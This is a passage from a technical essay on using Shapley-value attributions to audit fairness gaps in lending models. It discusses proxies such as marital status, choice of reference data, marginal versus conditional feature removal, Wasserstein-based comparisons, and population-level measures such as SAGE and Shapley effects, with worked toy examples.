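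The retrained model's output did not depend on sex, so that feature's share of the gap fell to zero. But the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap fell only to 0.184. The shares rose instead for marital status and relationship, both proxies for sex in these data. Relationship is an especially direct proxy because its possible values include "husband" and "wife".

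Datta and colleagues had found much the same with four types of model trained on the Adult data. When the models received gender as an input, the correlation between gender and the predicted outcome was between 0.213 and 0.220. Without that input, it was between 0.215 and 0.218, although gender's measured influence was then exactly zero. Even in a model that received gender, randomising marital status reduced the gap by about 0.09, while randomising gender reduced it by 0.07.

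A proxy can narrow a gap between groups. In a model that predicts arrests, drug history was correlated with race, but randomising it increased the gap between racial groups, so using drug history made the predictions more equal.

The lender could hide postcode's role without changing anybody's score, by switching to the equivalent model that reads the matching district code:

| Model reads | Income | Postcode | District code | Gap |
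|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and postcode | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Income and district code | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

If the law prohibited the use of postcodes, the second model would appear to comply. The sum rule guarantees the total of 22.5, but not how it is divided among the features. The auditor needs attributions only for that division, because she can get the total by subtracting one group's average score from the other's.

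Begley and colleagues reply that the total keeps unfairness visible. A developer can move the gap from one feature to another, but cannot reduce the sum of the shares without reducing the gap. This is an advantage over importance scores that have no fixed total. The points removed from the share for sex had to be added to other shares, and anyone who read the full list could see them under marital status and relationship. The reply is much weaker if an auditor looks only at the protected feature's share, or if a model divides the gap into small shares across dozens of proxies.

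Another of their experiments shows that a protected feature can also have a large share in a model with almost no gap. They corrected the Adult model by using an existing method for enforcing parity to train a second function, which they added to the model's output. Shapley values are linear, so the corrected model's shares are the original shares plus those of the correction. In the corrected model, marital status and other features still pushed the gap one way, while sex and relationship pushed it back by almost the same amount. An auditor who judged the models by sex's share alone would therefore prefer the retrained model, with its gap of 0.184, to the corrected one.

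US lenders could not use such a correction if it required sex as an input. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020), written at the card company Discover, explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out methods that use a protected characteristic in training or prediction. A lender may still estimate the characteristic from surnames and addresses to assess a finished model. Errors in the estimate then affect the gap and every feature's share of it.

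### One gap and several divisions

The division can also change when the model stays the same. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, use the Shapley value in two stages. The first stage treats the two groups as the players. If v(1) and v(2) are the values of some measure for each group alone, and v(1,2) is its value for everyone, the groups' Shapley values are

$$\varphi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(1,2) + v(1) - v(2)\bigr], \qquad \varphi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(1,2) + v(2) - v(1)\bigr]$$

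The difference between the two groups' values is v(1) − v(2), so the first stage reproduces the ordinary gap. The second stage divides each group's value among the features, and the differences between the groups' feature scores add up to the gap.

Keeping the groups separate helps show who would gain or lose if a feature were removed. If a feature raises approval rates for both men and women, but men's by more, removing it narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If it raises men's rate and lowers women's, removing it can help women. The lender's income feature adds an average of 20 points in group A and 5 in group B, so ignoring it would narrow the gap by lowering both averages.

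Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied the method to the same census data with four features. Their measure was the true positive rate, the proportion of people earning over $50,000 whom the model identifies correctly, divided by the 0.5 that random guessing would achieve. The gap between men and women was 0.482, or about 24 percentage points before that division. They compared five rules, including these three:

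| Rule | Age | Weekly hours | Education | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.430 | 0.281 | 0.067 | −0.296 |
| Consensus value | 0.624 | 0.250 | −0.043 | −0.349 |
| Equal surplus | 0.817 | 0.218 | −0.152 | −0.402 |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 0.482. Age's share is almost twice as large under equal surplus as under the Shapley value, and the 95% confidence intervals, 0.707 to 0.928 and 0.366 to 0.493, don't overlap. The intervals reflect the uncertainty from sampling people, but not from choosing a rule. Education's share changes sign depending on the rule, although none of its three values differs significantly from zero.

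To make the conclusions more robust, they count a feature as a source of unfairness only if the groups differ significantly under at least three of the five rules. Age, weekly hours and marital status pass this test. But the rules are not independent, because the consensus value is the average of the Shapley value and equal surplus. The test supports the claim that these features matter to the gap, but not any particular figure for how much.

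Marital status reduces the gap here, but Begley and colleagues found that it was a major source of the gap. The results are compatible because one study divides a gap in true positive rates among people with high incomes, while the other divides a gap in predicted probability among everyone, and the two studies use different sets of features. A statement such as "marital status drives the gender gap" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure and the features used.

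The method does detect a successful correction. After the researchers adjusted the model's decisions to equalise error rates, the gap fell to 0.047, with a confidence interval that included zero, and no feature's contribution differed significantly between men and women. The gap alone could have shown an auditor that the correction worked, but dividing it among features adds evidence that it was not small merely because large contributions cancelled out.

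### The score or the decision

An auditor also has to choose whether to explain the lender's scores or its decisions. Applicants experience the decisions and may never see their scores. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 25. Low-income applicants score 10 or 20 and high-income applicants score 30 or 60, so the decision depends on income alone. The lender approves three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B, and postcode's share of that 50-percentage-point gap is zero.

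Other cut-offs give other divisions. The table uses Shapley values against (0,0), with gaps and shares in percentage points:

| Minimum score for approval | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Income's share | Postcode's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 50% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 | 75% | 25% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

These divisions are consistent with the division of the score. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the gap in average scores equals the gap in approval rates added up over every possible cut-off. For the lender, the approval gap is 25 percentage points for cut-offs above 10 and up to 20, and 50 points for those above 20 and up to 60, so the gap in average scores is 10 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.5 = 22.5. The features' shares add up in the same way. All of postcode's 7.5 points come from cut-offs above 30, so a lender with a cut-off of 25 could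 truthfully say that postcode affects the scores but not who gets a loan.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prefer to assess the score because lenders often choose a cut-off only after developing the model, and may use the score in several ways. This is a good reason to assess the score during development. Once the lender has set a cut-off, an auditor who wants to explain unequal approvals should analyse the approvals rather than the scores.

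The published methods don't all explain the same output. The SHAP article divides a gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Begley and colleagues divide a gap in probabilities, which equals the expected gap in decisions only if the system decides at random with those probabilities. For example, if everyone in one group has a probability of 0.6 and everyone in the other has 0.4, the gap in probabilities is 0.2. But a system with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so the gap in decisions would be 1.

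### Equal averages and unequal outcomes

If every feature has the same mean attribution in both groups, the sum rule guarantees that the groups' mean outputs are equal. But demographic parity often requires the output to have the same distribution in each group, which is stricter. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, prove that matching attributions between groups one feature at a time is neither necessary nor sufficient for this stricter parity.

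Their proof that it is not sufficient uses the model x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. The two features match for everyone in one group and differ for everyone in the other. With the whole population as the reference, marginal removal gives these attributions:

| Group | x₁, x₂ | Attributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0, 0 | −½, ½ | 0 |
| Matching | 1, 1 | ½, −½ | 0 |
| Different | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 |
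| Different | 0, 1 | −½, −½ | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups. The attribution is ½ for half of the people in each group and −½ for the other half, so its mean is zero. But a lender that approved applicants with outputs above zero would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first.

Parity does not require equal mean attributions either, because opposite differences can cancel. In another of their examples, the model adds two features. The first averages 2 in one group and −2 in the other, and the second has these averages reversed. The output has the same distribution in both groups, so the strict form of parity holds, but the two features' shares of the gap are 4 and −4.

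### Comparing whole distributions

Mougan and colleagues propose comparing the features' attributions jointly instead of one at a time. They say a model gives "equal treatment" if the whole list of attributions has the same distribution in each group. In the table above, the attributions have opposite signs in the first group and the same sign in the second, so the model does not give equal treatment.

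Equal treatment implies parity under any complete attribution method. If the full list of attributions has the same distribution in both groups, so does its sum, and the model's output is that sum plus a constant. But whether a model satisfies equal treatment can depend on the method. If a method credited the entire output to one feature, equal treatment would require only parity.

To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from their attributions. They score the inspector by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If treatment is equal, this probability is 0.5 for any inspector, so a value significantly different from 0.5 is evidence against equal treatment.

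Simulations with 10,000 cases included a feature correlated with the protected group. The inspector detected unequal treatment when the outcome depended on that feature. When the outcome did not depend on it, the inspector's score stayed near 0.5, but an inspector that used the raw features instead of the attributions raised a false alarm. On US census income data, attributions revealed more about people's race than the model's outputs did, and education was a particularly strong proxy for race.

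A result of 0.5 is weaker evidence than a significant failure, because the inspector may be too simple to detect a difference. The main experiments used logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributions. It would do no better than chance on the matching and different groups above, whatever its weights, because only the combination of the two signs identifies the group. A two-level decision tree could separate the groups perfectly.

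The name "equal treatment" also overstates what the test shows. Ferrara, one of the test's authors, argues in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats the groups differently. But the toy lender gives the same score and the same attributions to any two applicants with the same income and postcode, whatever their group. With enough applicants in the same proportions, an inspector would still beat chance, because group A has more applicants with high incomes. The test detects that the groups differ in features that the model uses. That is useful for finding proxies, but it doesn't establish that the model applies different rules to different groups.

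Miroshnikov and colleagues compare distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. For two groups of equal size, an auditor can compute it by sorting the scores in each group, pairing them by rank and averaging the absolute differences. The lender's sorted scores are 10, 30, 60 and 60 in group A and 10, 10, 20 and 30 in group B. The differences are 0, 20, 40 and 30, which average 22.5. This equals the gap in means because group A's score is at least as high as group B's at every rank.

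The gap in means and the Wasserstein distance differ when each group has an advantage in some part of the distribution. For x₁ − x₂, one group's outputs are 0 and 0 and the other's are −1 and 1, so the gap in means is zero but the Wasserstein distance is 1. Miroshnikov and colleagues split the distance into the parts that favour each group, each ½ here. The gap in means is the difference between these parts, so it can be zero even when both are large.

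To explain the distance between the groups' outputs, the method first calculates a separate Wasserstein distance between the groups' attributions for each feature. These feature distances need not add up to the output distance. For x₁ − x₂, both feature distances are zero because each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups.

Applying the Shapley formula to the distance between the groups makes the feature attributions sum to that distance again. The value function measures how far apart the groups are when only some features are known. Neither x₁ nor x₂ separates the groups alone, but together they produce a distance of 1, so each receives ½.

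## The choice of reference and of how a feature is removed

Income's 15 points and postcode's 7.5 in the lender's gap depend on the reference (0,0), a low earner in postcode 0. Other references give other divisions:

| Reference | Income | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| (1,1) | 17.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| (1,0) | 12.5 | 10 | 22.5 |
| (0,1) | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Each member of A against each member of B | 15.625 | 6.875 | 22.5 |

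The model, the applicants and the Shapley formula are the same in every row. The shares differ because high income is worth more in postcode 1, so income's share depends on where the comparison starts. If the reference has income r_I and postcode r_P, the shares are

$$\text{income} = 15 + 5r_P - 2.5r_I, \qquad \text{postcode} = 7.5 - 5r_P + 2.5r_I$$

The reference terms cancel in the sum, so two auditors using different references could divide the same gap differently among the features, and readers could not tell from the totals that the references differed.

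The choice of reference also changes the total to be attributed when an analyst explains a single decision. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) explain why a model gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. The average risk was 0.14 among all applicants and 0.05 among accepted ones. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each receive an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, they receive 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Merrick and Taly consider the second comparison more appropriate, because someone who asks about a refusal wants to know how the case differed from the successful ones.

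The axioms can't be used to determine which comparison is right, because they apply only once a value function has been chosen. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that a ranking means little without those assumptions.

### Using a set of cases as the reference

An analyst who distrusts any single reference can use many. Merrick and Taly prove that, under marginal removal, the Shapley values against a set R are the average of the values against each of its members:

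$$\varphi_i(x, R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\varphi_i(x, r)$$

In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) average the attributions over both the cases to explain and the references. If the cases are group A and the references are group B, the averaged attributions add up to the gap between the groups' mean outputs. This is the last row of the table.

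This comparison is arguably the natural one for a gap, because the auditor is already asking about A relative to B, and swapping the groups only reverses the signs. It also divides the gap in the same way as marginal removal with all eight applicants as the reference, because comparisons between members of the same group cancel out on average.

A large reference set can still mislead. In Merrick and Taly's version of the moving-company example, the system hires only men who are good lifters. Ninety per cent of the applicants are men, and half are good lifters. For a man the system hires, marginal removal gives lifting 0.45 and gender 0.05, although the system requires both. Gender scores low because nearly everyone in the reference set is male. If the references covered all four combinations of the two features equally, each feature would score 0.375.

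Drawing reference values uniformly can produce a large attribution for a feature even when the person's value is a common one. When Merrick and Taly did this for a model of census incomes, almost the whole attribution for one person went to capital gains. That person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of people in the data, but a uniform draw almost never returns exactly zero, so nearly every reference value differed from theirs.

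Averaging over references can also hide a feature's influence, because positive and negative scores offset each other. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a mean score of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. Yet it had the largest absolute score of any feature against more than 60% of the references, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. An auditor should look at the spread across references as well as the mean.

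A black image may be a reasonable reference for a picture, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that tabular data rarely have a neutral point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can shift the attribution. *RelShap*, however, finds that choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions. That is fair if the analyst has already decided to compare cases with the whole population, but it doesn't help her choose between all applicants and accepted ones as the reference.

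Hwang and colleagues point out that each reference distribution defines its own target, so estimates against different distributions needn't converge on the same scores, even with more computing.

### Marginal and conditional removal

The analyst must also decide whether the known features should affect how she fills in the missing ones. Write x_S for the applicant's values on the known features S, and X for a randomly chosen person. The two usual value functions are

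$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

where S̄ is the set of missing features. Marginal removal fills the gaps from anybody in the population, and conditional removal only from people who match the applicant on the known features. The two agree if the features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with the simplest possible duplicate. The model is f = x₁, and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 0 or 1, equally often. For a case with both features at 1, the values of v are:

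| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, learning x₂ never changes v, so x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 0. Under conditional removal, whichever feature comes first reveals the answer and gets the whole ½, and the second adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature ¼. Both pairs add up to ½, so both satisfy the sum rule, even though the duplicate x₂ gets nothing in one and half the total in the other.

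### Staying true to the model

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with a causal argument. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the income entered into the model. The two normally match, but an analyst can enter a different number without changing anything else on the form. The entered values cause the model's output, regardless of how the applicant's real attributes affect one another. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore the average output when the others keep their usual joint distribution, which is what marginal removal computes.

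Conditional removal can also obscure discrimination. Merrick and Taly consider a second hiring model that accepts every man and rejects every woman. For a man who lifts well, conditional removal gives gender and lifting 0.05 each, because every good lifter in the data is male. Marginal removal gives gender 0.10 and lifting nothing, which describes that model much better. Merrick and Taly prove that marginal removal gives an unused feature a score of zero for every reference distribution.

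In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither form of removal is right in general. They favour marginal removal for a borrower who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. In their test on peer-to-peer loans, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value for that feature. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking.

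That result is less impressive than it looks, because the model was linear on the log-odds scale. With weight βᵢ and average μᵢ, a feature's marginal score is

$$\varphi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

This is exactly how much the output falls when the analyst sets the feature to its average, so the test had to favour marginal removal. It shows what the scores mean for somebody who can change one entry at a time, but a real borrower who earns more may also save more.

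### Staying true to the data

Marginal removal produces combinations of feature values that can't occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with a feature x₃ that the developer computed as x₁ × x₂. Replacing x₃ with another person's value breaks that equation, so the model scores an input unlike anything in its training data. If the lender's model received both postcode and district code, marginal removal would make it score applicants whose codes disagree. The scores for these impossible applicants would affect every real applicant's explanation but no real applicant's score.

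Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured the damage in an experiment where the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features copied the opposite value. They trained a model that identified these outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores.

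With very little noise, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong, rising to two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal produced far fewer errors. Marginal removal caused the errors by combining values from different cases, creating outliers that the model then flagged.

Conditional removal also suits an analyst who cares more about the world than about one model. Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by average absolute score recovered more of the true 40 under conditional removal than under marginal removal, because conditional removal shared credit with correlated genes that the model had dropped. Marginal removal also shared credit among correlated genes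 when they used a different model that spread its weights over them, so changing the model is an alternative to conditional removal.

The main drawback of conditional removal is that it requires estimating which people match, because most sets of features have few or no exact matches in the data. In the rare case that Sundararajan and Najmi constructed, an unused feature got as much credit as the one the model used. When all of a person's values are unique, every feature gets equal credit. On data from 442 diabetes patients, adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten scores identical.

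Analysts avoid this by smoothing the data, assuming a normal distribution or training a second model to fill in the gaps. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores changed with the amount of smoothing, and saw no clear way to choose that amount. The results of an audit by conditional removal therefore depend partly on how the auditor models the population.

### Which audit question each method answers

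The disagreement is easier to resolve once the auditor has stated her question. If the law forbids a lender to use a feature, she needs to know whether the model responds to that input, and marginal removal is the better guide. If she suspects that permitted features carry information about forbidden ones, conditional removal is relevant, because it can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index got credit in a mortality model that excluded it, because it correlated with features the model used. They suggest that this property could help detect bias, though simpler checks of correlation are also available.

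Group membership is such a feature at the lender. Suppose the auditor adds it to the list and uses all eight applicants as the reference. The gap then divides as follows:

| Removal | Income | Postcode | Group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 15.6 | 6.9 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 8.0 | 3.4 | 11.1 | 22.5 |

The first row correctly implies that the model doesn't use group membership, and the second that knowing someone's group helps predict the score. But group membership comes first in a third of the orders and is credited with the whole gap in each of them, which accounts for 7.5 of its 11.1 points. A large conditional score for group membership therefore mostly restates the gap and is weak evidence of a proxy.

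When group membership is not listed as a feature, conditional removal attributes 15.8 to income and 6.7 to postcode, almost the same as marginal removal, because the two features are only weakly correlated. Most of the difference in the table comes from listing group membership as a third feature.

Neither method shows what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. *Shapley Explanations*, a review that sorts the methods by the questions they can answer, distinguishes a borrower's question "What if I resubmit the form with a higher income?" from "What if I earn more?" The first is about the model, while the second also depends on effects in the world, since a higher income may increase savings. Conditional removal doesn't reliably answer the second question either, because it can't distinguish an effect of income from a correlation caused by a third factor.

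Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third value function for this purpose. It fills in the missing features with the values they would take if somebody actually set the known ones:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Each score then splits into a direct effect, through the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, through changes in other features. Marginal scores contain only direct effects. In one of their examples, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Marginal removal gives a 13-degree day the same explanation in autumn and winter, whereas the causal version gives different explanations because 13 degrees is warm for winter.

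The unused duplicate's share of the total now depends on the causes as well:

| Question | Removal | Duplicate's share |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model respond to this input? | Marginal | None |
| Does this feature help to predict the output? | Conditional | Half |
| Would changing it in the world change the output? | Causal | Half if x₂ causes x₁; none if x₁ causes x₂ or a third factor causes both |

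The causal version suits many questions about discrimination, but the auditor has to know or assume which features cause which, and a lender can challenge her figures by disputing those assumptions.

### Local and regional references

Some recent work tries to make the reference depend on the case. *Regional Explanations* shows why that might help, even when the features are independent. Suppose a lender's model uses only income if an applicant has a job, and only savings otherwise. Employment, income and savings are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is the value of whichever feature the model uses, income or savings. For an employed applicant with high income and high savings, the output exceeds the average by ½. Marginal removal attributes ⅜ to income and ⅛ to savings, although the model did not use her savings.

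The ⅛ comes from references without jobs. If she were compared only with other employed applicants, her savings would score zero. *Regional Explanations* proposes R-LOCO, a method that forms such comparison groups automatically. It measures how much worse each prediction becomes without each feature, clusters cases in which the same features matter, and gives each case the average importance of each feature in its cluster. These averages measure how much a feature helps prediction. They don't divide the output among the features, so they can't replace the shares of a gap.

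*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) compares a case with slightly altered copies of itself. A feature's attribution is the average change in the variance of the output when the analyst fixes that feature. The attributions are Shapley values and add up exactly to minus the local variance, not to an output difference. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, an attribution is −wᵢ² times the variance of the alterations, so weights of 3 and −3 get the same attribution. The method can therefore show which inputs the model is sensitive to near one applicant, but not which of them raised her score. The differences between the groups' average attributions would also not add up to 22.5.

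For integrated gradients, researchers have tried averaging over references from the data, or weighting candidates by suitability. *FRInGe* (2026) instead defines the reference through the model's predicted probabilities, so the analyst does not have to pick input values. This helps with images and text, where a blank input may be meaningless, but someone must still decide which prediction counts as neutral.

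### Who should choose

Merrick and Taly want the reference to be "consciously chosen by the explainee", the person who needs the explanation. A refused borrower might reasonably choose accepted applicants. In an audit, the person who needs the explanation is the auditor or the supervisor she acts for, and the lender has an interest in the answer. Laberge and colleagues showed that an audited party's choice of reference data can cut a sensitive feature's score by up to 90%.

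The auditor should therefore choose the reference, the list of features and the form of removal herself, preferably before she sees any scores. She also needs to obtain the reference data independently or verify how the lender selected it. If both direct use and proxies matter, she can run both forms of removal, as Ferrara does for the equal-treatment test on four census tasks.

Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Disclosing them shows readers which comparison the auditor made, but not how much the choices affected the result, so she should also report the shares under other defensible references. For the toy lender, income's share of the gap ranges from 12.5 to 20 points and postcode's from 2.5 to 10. Income has the larger share under every reference in the table, so she can report that ranking with much more confidence than any one pair of figures.

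## Dividing accuracy or variance over a whole population

The auditor's shares depend on a reference applicant because she divides each applicant's score among the features before averaging. She could instead divide a quantity that describes all the applicants together, such as the variance of their scores or the model's accuracy. The comparison is then with a model that uses no features and gives everyone the same output, so she doesn't have to pick a reference applicant, though she still has to decide how to remove a feature.

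### Three quantities to divide

Shapley effects, SAGE and population importance all apply the Shapley formula, but to different value functions. Here, f_S denotes the model's average output among people who have the same values for the features in S, and f_∅ denotes its average output over everyone. Averaging over the features outside S in this way is called conditional removal.

Shapley effects divide the variance of the model's output:

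$$w(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(f_S(X_S)\bigr), \qquad \sum_i \varphi_i = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\bigr)$$

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) recommends Shapley effects for correlated inputs, partly because they are never negative. Knowing more about a person can't reduce the variance explained. For 2x₁ − x₂ with two features that are always equal, the covariance rule gives shares of 2 and −1, whereas the Shapley effects are ½ and ½. The Shapley effects are easier to chart, but they don't show that x₂ offsets part of x₁'s contribution.

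SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, comes from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. It divides the model's accuracy. Write Y for the true outcome and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr], \qquad \sum_i \varphi_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr]$$

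The shares add up to the loss that the model removes, compared with predicting its average output for everyone.

Population importance doesn't describe any particular model. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, replace f_S with f*_S, the best possible predictor that uses only the features in S. With V for any measure of accuracy and N for the full set of features,

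$$v(S) = V(f^*_S), \qquad \sum_i \varphi_i = V(f^*_N) - V(f^*_\varnothing)$$

To compare the three on the toy lender, suppose that its score is a forecast of how much each applicant will be worth to it. The true figures turn out to be 45 for every high-income applicant and 12.5 for every low-income one, whatever the postcode. (These happen to be the average scores of the two income groups.) With squared error as the loss, the eight applicants give:

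| Known features | Variance of the output explained | Loss the model removes | Loss the best predictor removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 264.1 | 264.1 | 264.1 |
| Postcode | 192.6 | −76.1 | 17.6 |
| Both | 385.9 | 142.2 | 264.1 |

The Shapley formula turns each column into shares, and the first set is the same as the variance shares from Mase and colleagues' method:

| | Shapley effect | SAGE | Population importance |
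|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 228.7 | 241.2 | 255.3 |
| Postcode | 157.2 | −99.0 | 8.8 |
| Sum | 385.9 | 142.2 | 264.1 |

Postcode changes the scores a lot, makes them less accurate, and is almost useless for predicting what an applicant is worth. Its 8.8 points of population importance come only from its correlation with income. All three figures are correct, but a reader can learn very little from any one of them unless the auditor names the quantity being divided.

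### What a model relies on and what is predictive

The measures in the table address two different audit questions. Shapley effects and SAGE describe the lender's model and would change if the lender replaced it, while population importance describes the population and would stay the same. A supervisor who wants to know what drives current decisions needs a measure of the model. Population importance is more relevant to whether a lender has any predictive reason to collect postcodes, which could matter if the lender defends their use as a business necessity. However, Williamson and Feng warn against a causal reading, because a feature can predict an outcome well without affecting it.

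SAGE needs true outcomes, which makes it awkward for the supervisor to use. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so refused applicants, who may interest an auditor most, have no outcomes to compare with their scores.

SAGE can also give zero to a feature that changes the output for nearly everyone. Take two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The true outcome is x₁ + x₂, but the model predicts x₁ + 2x₂, giving x₂ twice its proper weight. The model's error would be x₂ if it ignored x₂, and is −x₂ when it uses it, so the size of the error is the same. The SAGE values are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the Shapley effects are 1 and 4. An auditor who dropped x₂ because of its SAGE value would miss the source of 80% of the variance in people's scores.

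A negative or zero SAGE value is still useful for monitoring a model for faults. In one experiment on bank marketing data, researchers shifted every month entry forward by one, and the feature's SAGE value fell well below its value on clean data. They could also use SAGE to detect call durations that they had converted from minutes to seconds or hours.

### The link to individual scores

Dividing a population's accuracy sounds like the opposite of averaging individual attributions, but SAGE does both. For a single case with features x and outcome y, define

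$$v_{x,y}(S) = \ell(f_\varnothing, y) - \ell(f_S(x_S), y)$$

Averaging the value functions of all cases gives v_f(S). Because Shapley values are linear, applying the Shapley formula to this average gives the same result as applying it to each case and then averaging. A feature's SAGE value is therefore the mean, over all cases, of its Shapley values for the loss.

For example, the lender's low-income applicant in postcode 1 has a true worth of 12.5, so predicting 28.75 for her gives a squared error of 264.1. Predicting from her income alone removes all of this error. Predicting from her postcode alone raises the prediction to 46.7 and the error to 1,167.4, and using both leaves an error of 56.3. Her individual Shapley values are 687.6 for income and −479.8 for postcode, which add up to the 207.8 by which the model reduces her squared error. The averages over all eight applicants are 241.2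 for income and −99.0 for postcode.

Signed means of ordinary SHAP values were zero for every feature when the population was its own reference. Signed means of the loss-based values here are not zero, because giving the model more features changes its average loss but not its average output. The improvement therefore comes from dividing the loss instead of the output. Working at the population level does save computation, though, since estimating SAGE directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining every case and averaging.

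### The best possible classifier

For a classifier, a common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The best possible classifier gives each label its actual probability given the features. If an analyst removes some features conditionally, what remains is the best possible classifier for the others, and its expected loss is the entropy H(Y | X_S), the average uncertainty about the label once the features in S are known. The value function is then

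$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S)$$

which is the mutual information between the label and those features. Adding feature i to S raises it by the conditional mutual information I(Y; Xᵢ | X_S), so the SAGE value is a weighted average of such terms:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\; I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$$

Suppose a label is 0 or 1 equally often and two features always equal it. Whichever feature is considered first removes one bit of uncertainty about the label and the other removes none, so each scores half a bit when averaged over the two orders.

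For an optimal model, no term in this average can be negative, and SAGE coincides with population importance. Neither holds for a flawed model such as the lender's. The match with population importance also requires conditional removal. The SAGE experiments used marginal removal, which is much easier to compute and keeps the same total but doesn't preserve the match.

### Credit for correlated features

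Critics object most to how these methods treat correlation. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show that SAGE assigns importance to a feature that isn't in the true model, because that feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the one relevant feature. They argue that this leads to false discoveries in science.

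Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, works out a similar case exactly. The model is 2x₁ + x₃, each feature has variance 1, and the unused x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁:

| Feature | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.72 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1.28 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 |

On its own, x₂ explains 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 of the variance. It comes before x₁ in half of the orders, so it gets half of that, or 1.28. Gnasso doesn't think either column is wrong, because the two forms of removal measure different things.

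The shares also don't show why a feature got its credit. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that with independent inputs, each effect is the feature's own contribution plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. But *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that Shapley effects don't distinguish interaction from dependence. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 equally often, the model x₁x₂ has effects of ½ and ½. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the model is x₁, the effects are again ½ and ½, even though this model uses only x₁ and the first needs both features.

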